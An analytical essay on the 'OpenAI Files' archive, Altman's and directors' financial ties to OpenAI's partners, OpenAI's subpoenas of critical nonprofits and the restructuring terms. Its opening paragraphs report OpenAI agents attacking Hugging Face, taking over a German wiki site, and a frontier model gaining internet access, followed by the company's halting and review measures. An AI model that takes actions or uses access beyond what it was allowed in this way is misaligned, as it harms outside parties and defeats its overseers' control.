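After the archive was published, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate for six days, but critics thought this was too little time and access. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity" around the beginning of October. The company had reportedly known for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, but had not disclosed it before independent researchers did. OpenAI conceded that it needed clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

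OpenAI has, however, interrupted its own work. Axios reported in August that the company was pausing some training for two weeks. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during frontier training, built a central system for halting jobs, and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. These steps delayed a company in a close race, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that products always come first, although OpenAI took them only after things had gone wrong.

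OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the same week it alerted the affected organisations. The company said they had been "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", and reports alleged that they had shared confidential material with an outside AI safety group. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers".

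It is too early to accept that description. Nolan noted that nobody outside knew exactly what the researchers had shared or with whom, and Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI explained that California law protects employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties. The case also differs from the exit agreements, which punished people for any criticism, because most companies would dismiss staff for leaking confidential technical information. The dismissals may still discourage other employees from talking to the outside groups that OpenAI has begun to admit.

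### Altman's investments

The archive's publishers argued that Altman had played down his financial interest in OpenAI. He holds no direct shares, but he invested in companies that do business with it, including the fusion company Helion, the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences, Reddit, the payments company Stripe and the chip startup Rain AI. The publishers compiled a "best guess" at his portfolio from public sources.

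A portfolio of this kind can show a potential conflict of interest, because a person with money in two companies may be tempted to favour one at the other's expense. Self-dealing is a much stronger charge. A critic would have to show that Altman used his position to influence a deal and that he gained from it unfairly, for example because OpenAI overpaid or because disinterested directors never approved the terms. A list of investments shows neither. The Tech Oversight Project described the board members' ties as "potential conflicts of interest", but its director's statement that Altman had used his position for his own gain went beyond the evidence.

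In May 2026, Musk's lawyers showed the court a document that replaced much of the guesswork about Altman's investments. It listed nine companies that he had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. His stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The table lists the five companies with the most detail available.

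| Company | Altman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI | Altman's known role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | $1.7 billion | Agreement in 2024 on future energy supply | Proposed working together in 2022; says he was recused from the 2024 deal |
| Stripe | $633 million | Has a deal with OpenAI | Unclear |
| Retro Biosciences | $258 million | Has a deal with OpenAI | Unclear |
| Reddit | Over $600 million in 2024, sold by the end of 2025 | Content partnership in May 2024 | Took part in negotiations; says the board was to approve final terms |
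| Cerebras | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal | Unclear |

The other four were Lattice, Humane, Software Applications and Formation Bio. The size of a deal is a poor measure of the conflict of interest. Cerebras had by far the largest contract in the table, but Altman would have gained only about $3 million if that contract had doubled the chipmaker's value.

Rain AI was not among the nine. Ithildin's *Sam Altman*, an anonymous online profile, says that Altman invested in Rain in 2018 and that OpenAI signed a letter of intent in 2019 to buy $51 million of Rain's chips. A letter of intent normally records a plan to buy, so this is weak evidence that Rain received any money from OpenAI.

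Reddit is a more serious case. Altman helped negotiate a data deal worth $200 million, according to GeekWire, while he owned a large stake in Reddit. He called the arrangement a "standard corporate recusal" because other people were in the room and the board would approve any final terms. Board approval is a safeguard, but in a full recusal he would also have stayed out of the negotiations.

### Helion in full

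Helion is the best-documented link. Altman was friends with its founders, first invested in 2015 and put in $375 million in 2021. He testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. OpenAI signed an energy agreement with Helion in 2024. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. He chaired Helion until he left its board in March 2026, when the two companies were exploring a larger deal.

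The recusal therefore covered the agreement but not the recommendation that came before it. Once a chief executive has recommended a supplier, the employees who deal with that supplier know what he wants, even if he takes no part in the negotiations.

Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by the House Oversight Committee (2026). Helion has no revenue, and private investors had valued it at $5.4 billion. At the proposed valuation, OpenAI would have bought less than 2% of the company, while the paper value of Altman's existing stake would have risen from $1.7 billion to about $11 billion. Some employees avoided the Slack channel about the proposal because they feared their comments might end up in court. This is the clearest evidence of a serious conflict, but it does not prove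 self-dealing, because disinterested directors could still reject the proposal.

### The directors and the House inquiry

The OpenAI Files makes a similar argument about the nonprofit's independent directors, saying that some had invested in companies that benefit from partnerships with OpenAI and that OpenAI had announced no recusals from the decision on restructuring. The investments may be on record, but the conflict is an inference. OpenAI has no general duty to announce recusals, so the lack of an announcement does not show that no director stepped aside. OpenAI's March 2024 announcement of three new directors stated that Fidji Simo ran Instacart and sat on Shopify's board, but not what shares she held or how the board would handle business with either company. To make the case against any director, a critic would need to connect a stake to a particular deal and then to that director's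 vote.

At the trial, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disclosed shares in OpenAI worth almost $30 billion, stakes in two startups that Altman had backed, and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Musk's lawyers argued that these interests had led Brockman to support Altman. They might have, but Brockman had worked with Altman since 2015 and could have supported him without them. Altman confirmed that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, which supports the archive's claim that his lack of direct shares did not fully describe his financial ties to the company.

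Some directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 felt they knew too little about his investments to judge how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review does not mention this concern, but the company announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy the same day.

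On 8 May 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about the same problem. He was investigating whether executives use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies in which they have a personal stake. Comer took his facts about Helion and Brockman from press reports, so the letter does not corroborate them. But he also demanded records that the archive's publishers could not obtain. He asked for all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015 and a briefing on the audit committee that its board had created to review such conflicts, both by 22 May. The committee's records could show whether anyone independent had examined the Helion and Reddit deals before OpenAI agreed to them. On 12 May, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the US securities regulator to scrutinise OpenAI's filings before its stock market listing.

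## Press coverage, OpenAI's response and the effect on the restructuring

There is little sign that the archive influenced the terms the attorneys general agreed with OpenAI, although it came out four months earlier, early enough to have done so. Its clearest consequence may have been OpenAI's subpoena of Johnston two months after the launch, though the archive was only one possible reason for it.

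### Press coverage in June 2025

Reporters mostly summarised the archive, but emphasised different parts of it. On the day of the launch, Field focused on how much OpenAI's executives and directors stood to gain from the company's success. Two days later, Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, concentrated on doubts about Altman. Nolan also cited Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which the former OpenAI executives Dario and Daniela Amodei described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". The Decoder's *New platform calls for more transparency in OpenAI's AI development* (2025) was a single paragraph that relayed the publishers' hope of starting a public discussion.

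OpenAI declined to comment to Field and did not respond to Fortune, so readers had no reply to weigh against the archive's claims. Its silence is not evidence that the claims were true, since a company gains little by reopening old stories. Neither Field nor Nolan reported checking individual claims.

Nolan pointed out that media outlets had already published much of the information over the years. This limited the archive's potential influence. Reporters and regulators who had followed OpenAI closely would have known most of the facts, and the attorneys general could ask the company for documents that the archive's publishers had never seen.

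Some outlets made the archive sound more original than it was. The Decoder wrote that the site compiled "internal documents", although most of its sources were public. In Pakistan, The Express Tribune's *OpenAI files reveal profit shift, leadership concerns, and safety failures* called the archive an investigative report based on a year-long investigation. In India, Republic World's *OpenAI Files Reveal Power Struggles, Investor Pressure, and Broken Promises* (2025) noted that the site had more than 10,000 words. Republic World used ChatGPT, an OpenAI product, to summarise the site for its readers.

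Sceptical assessments were rare. Filonov, a journalist who runs a Telegram channel about startups, asked who was behind the site, because it had appeared just as relations between OpenAI and Microsoft were very strained. The question was reasonable, since Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake in the terms of the restructuring. But the publishers had denied receiving support from Microsoft, and Johnston had been collecting material for about a year, so the timing is weak evidence of a hidden sponsor. Neither Field nor Nolan raised the better objection that the publishers had gathered only evidence against OpenAI.

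### The tax complaint and the open letter

In July 2025, The Midas Project filed a complaint about OpenAI with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under the IRS rule that TechStory quotes, charities with OpenAI's tax status "must not be organized or operated for the benefit of private interests". The complaint relied on Altman's investments in OpenAI's business partners and on similar ties among other directors. One example was OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, who co-founded Sierra, a company that resells OpenAI's models to businesses.

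Investments alone do not prove a breach of this rule, and the complainants did not have the terms of each deal or the board's records. The best argument for filing the complaint is that the IRS can demand such records. The IRS does not normally disclose whether it is examining an organisation, and no result has become public.

Johnston also overstated one of his grounds when he said OpenAI had "actually admitted that they're now making restructuring decisions on behalf of investors". The company had admitted that its funding depended on a new structure, but a charity can accept investors' terms to pay for its mission without serving private interests.

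The Midas Project next organised an open letter to OpenAI with Encode, a small policy nonprofit. According to Encode, the letter put seven questions to the company:

- Would OpenAI keep its legal duty to put its charitable mission first?
- Would the restructuring disempower the nonprofit?
- Did the nonprofit's board members have financial conflicts of interest?
- What would happen to investors' profit caps?
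- Did OpenAI plan to commercialise AGI?
- Was it still committed to its charter?
- What was in the nonprofit's operating agreement with its for-profit subsidiary?

The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, dozens of nonprofits, more than 50 professors and nine former OpenAI employees. Futurism reported that Helen Toner, the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton and the actor Stephen Fry also signed. More than 10,000 people eventually added their names.

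The letter was in some ways more useful than the archive, because OpenAI could answer most of the letter's questions by publishing a document, but could dismiss an accusation about Altman's character as opinion. The October 2025 agreements later settled the questions about the caps, the legal duty and the nonprofit's powers, but others remain open. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI's website still had the charter, including its promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. But the company had given little indication of how it now regarded that promise.

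In 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law, SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Companies can be penalized under the law for not following their own published safety frameworks, so it gives legal force to the kind of check The Midas Project was founded to make. The threat of fines may also encourage companies to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain considers it a "watered-down version" of OpenAI's existing framework.

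### The subpoenas

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was paying its critics, because proof that he had secretly funded attacks on the company would have helped its countersuit against him. It had filed the countersuit in April 2025 over what it called a harassment campaign, and in mid-August a federal judge in Oakland refused to dismiss the counterclaims, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

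On the evening of 19 August, a process server knocked on the door of Johnston's home in Oklahoma. Johnston was in California and heard about the visit from his roommate, though Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* made it sound like a confrontation. Johnston received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for The Midas Project.

OpenAI's demands went far beyond Musk. According to Field, the company asked The Midas Project to name all its funders, with the date and amount of each donation, and to hand over every document and communication about OpenAI's governance and structure. Johnston said that in practice this meant listing every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. The request would also have covered the confidential conversations behind the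 archive, so complying could have identified his sources to the company they had criticised.

At least seven nonprofits reported receiving subpoenas from OpenAI: The Midas Project, Encode, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. In *OpenAI #15*, Mowshowitz reprinted the nine requests that Encode received. Most concerned Musk, Meta or Musk's attempt to buy OpenAI, but OpenAI also asked for everything Encode had on SB 53, a bill California's legislature was still debating. It reportedly asked LASST about two other state bills, one of which might have barred OpenAI's conversion.

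In August, a judge who had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's takeover attempt said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" the company was pursuing. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that by 29 August a magistrate judge had blocked, for the time being, further requests about Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any part Meta played in it. The order did not address whether OpenAI could demand a watchdog's files on its governance.

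Early coverage left out some of the demands. Gizmodo, relaying a San Francisco Standard report, described requests for documents about Musk and Meta. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, disclosed the rest in October, after the governor signed SB 53.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in his lawsuit, which raised questions about who was funding it. That explanation did not apply to The Midas Project, which had filed nothing. Kwon then said that several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. Johnston answered that his group was 19 months old and had never taken Musk's money. Landymore recounts that the group had even said Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". The Midas Project began at about the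 time Musk first sued, but an organisation that monitors AI companies had many other reasons to start in early 2024.

Kwon also argued that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate the request down. Many do, but negotiating is expensive for an organisation with one employee. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the nonprofits would face large legal bills whether they complied or fought. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the recipients, agreed that the countersuit entitled OpenAI to evidence of harassment by Musk. But he thought that OpenAI had to ask narrowly and show some basis for its suspicion, and that it had done neither.

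The journalist Timothy Lee said he had never heard of a company behaving like this in 20 years of covering such cases. He suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, without planning to harass its critics. This is plausible, but Mowshowitz pointed out that Kwon could in that case have apologised for the lawyers' excesses. Instead, Kwon called the subpoena to Encode "a routine step in litigation".

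Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, disagreed publicly, writing that "this doesn’t seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He compared the episode with the exit agreements that had threatened former employees' equity. He thought the lesson of that crisis was that OpenAI could lose people's trust merely by seeming to target "the little guy".

OpenAI did not get most of what it had demanded. Encode objected in writing and withheld its private communications. Kwon wrote in October that discovery in Encode's case was "now closed, and that's that", with most of the company's questions unanswered. Johnston also avoided handing over the full set of documents, and no judge appears to have ruled on the demands to The Midas Project. But he told Field that the episode "kind of made us uninsurable". Every insurer he approached for legal insurance refused, and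 at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

### Other pressures on the restructuring

The archive joined a campaign that was already well under way.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | OpenAI's board rejects a $97.4 billion offer from Musk and other investors |
| 4 March | A federal judge refuses to block the conversion |
| April | California nonprofits petition their attorney general; former employees and academics write to both attorneys general |
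| 5 May | OpenAI agrees to leave the nonprofit in control |
| **18 June** | **The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project publish the archive** |
| July | OpenAI's advisory commission on the nonprofit reports; The Midas Project files its tax complaint |
| August | The Midas Project and Encode publish the open letter; OpenAI serves subpoenas on its critics |
| 27–28 October | California and Delaware announce their terms |

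The two April appeals made different arguments. More than 50 leaders of California nonprofits wanted the state to ensure that the charity received adequate compensation for what it was giving up. Their coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, worried that OpenAI had used charitable assets for commercial purposes. Nonprofit Quarterly explains that these can include intellectual property, brand value and access to data. Not For Private Gain (2025), the letter from legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, opposed the transfer of control. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* emphasises that the letter's signatories objected regardless of how much the nonprofit was paid. They included Hinton and the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

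According to Fortune, the letter's signatories also argued to the attorneys general that ending the nonprofit's control would violate the fiduciary duty owed to its beneficiaries, the public, and would contradict OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. They warned the attorneys general that they would lose their own power to oversee the company. Less than a month later, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, conceding the signatories' main demand. The timing does not prove that the letter was decisive.

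Musk's lawsuit also put pressure on the restructuring. In March, the judge refused to block the conversion but offered an early trial (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). She considered it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. OpenAI and its investors therefore had to negotiate knowing that a court might later undo the deal. California's attorney general declined to join the suit, so the state pursued its terms separately.

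OpenAI also consulted people outside the company. Its advisory commission, which dealt mainly with the nonprofit's charitable work, reported in July, and the company publicised its "listening sessions" with civil society groups. Johnston complained that OpenAI sent him legal demands about an open letter he organised with many of the same groups.

### Effect on the final terms

No attorney general, legislator or court appears to have cited the archive. It may still have had some influence, since officials read many things they do not cite and the attorneys general negotiated in private, but the terms of the restructuring offer little evidence of it.

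The attorneys general let OpenAI remove the profit caps, which The Tech Oversight Project had asked it to keep. They preserved the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, but OpenAI had promised to do so before the archive existed. Giving the mission priority in safety decisions matches one of the archive's requests, but this was also central to the earlier campaign.

The requirement for conflict-of-interest policies and three board committees of independent directors also appears to match the archive, whose publishers had asked OpenAI to vet its leaders for conflicts. But US stock exchanges require similar committees at most listed companies, so OpenAI would probably have needed them before going public even without the archive. The agreements also cover risks to teenagers, which were not among the archive's four areas of concern, so the attorneys general evidently had priorities of their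 own.

The archive may have helped keep the subject in the news during the negotiations, but the evidence doesn't support any larger effect. The terms would probably have been much the same without it.

### Effect on later reporting and on OpenAI's critics

The archive anticipated much of the later criticism of OpenAI but did not supply the evidence for it. The New Yorker's reporters conducted their own interviews and obtained Sutskever's papers, and Musk's lawyers put Altman's investments on the record in court. The House Oversight Committee cited Reuters, The Wall Street Journal and a Forbes profile in its letter to Altman. By July 2026, the coalition writing in Fortune was warning prospective shareholders that they would bear the losses if the conflict between mission and profit ended in court. These critics shared the concerns of the archive's publishers, but they could have learned of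 the problems from the same news stories the publishers had used.

The subpoenas brought the archive some new readers. Page included the archive's web address in a list of the campaigns that connected the recipients, and Mowshowitz joked that it would be "a real shame" if people shared the links.

Page's list is also the best evidence that the archive affected how OpenAI treated its critics. The groups he named had all campaigned against the restructuring, and Kwon said such campaigning was why OpenAI suspected The Midas Project. But the Tech Oversight Project, which co-published the archive, had not reported receiving a subpoena by October 2025. If the archive alone had provoked OpenAI, its lawyers would probably have pursued both publishers. The open letter is at least as plausible a trigger, since it was more recent and OpenAI asked Encode about it by name.

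Whether or not OpenAI meant to silence these groups, they continued to scrutinise it. LASST and Encode, which both received subpoenas, went on to write the Not For Private Gain review of whether OpenAI was keeping to its agreements, and The Midas Project brought its allegations under SB 53. Smaller organisations without free lawyers may have been deterred from criticising the company. Encode had three employees and found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars.
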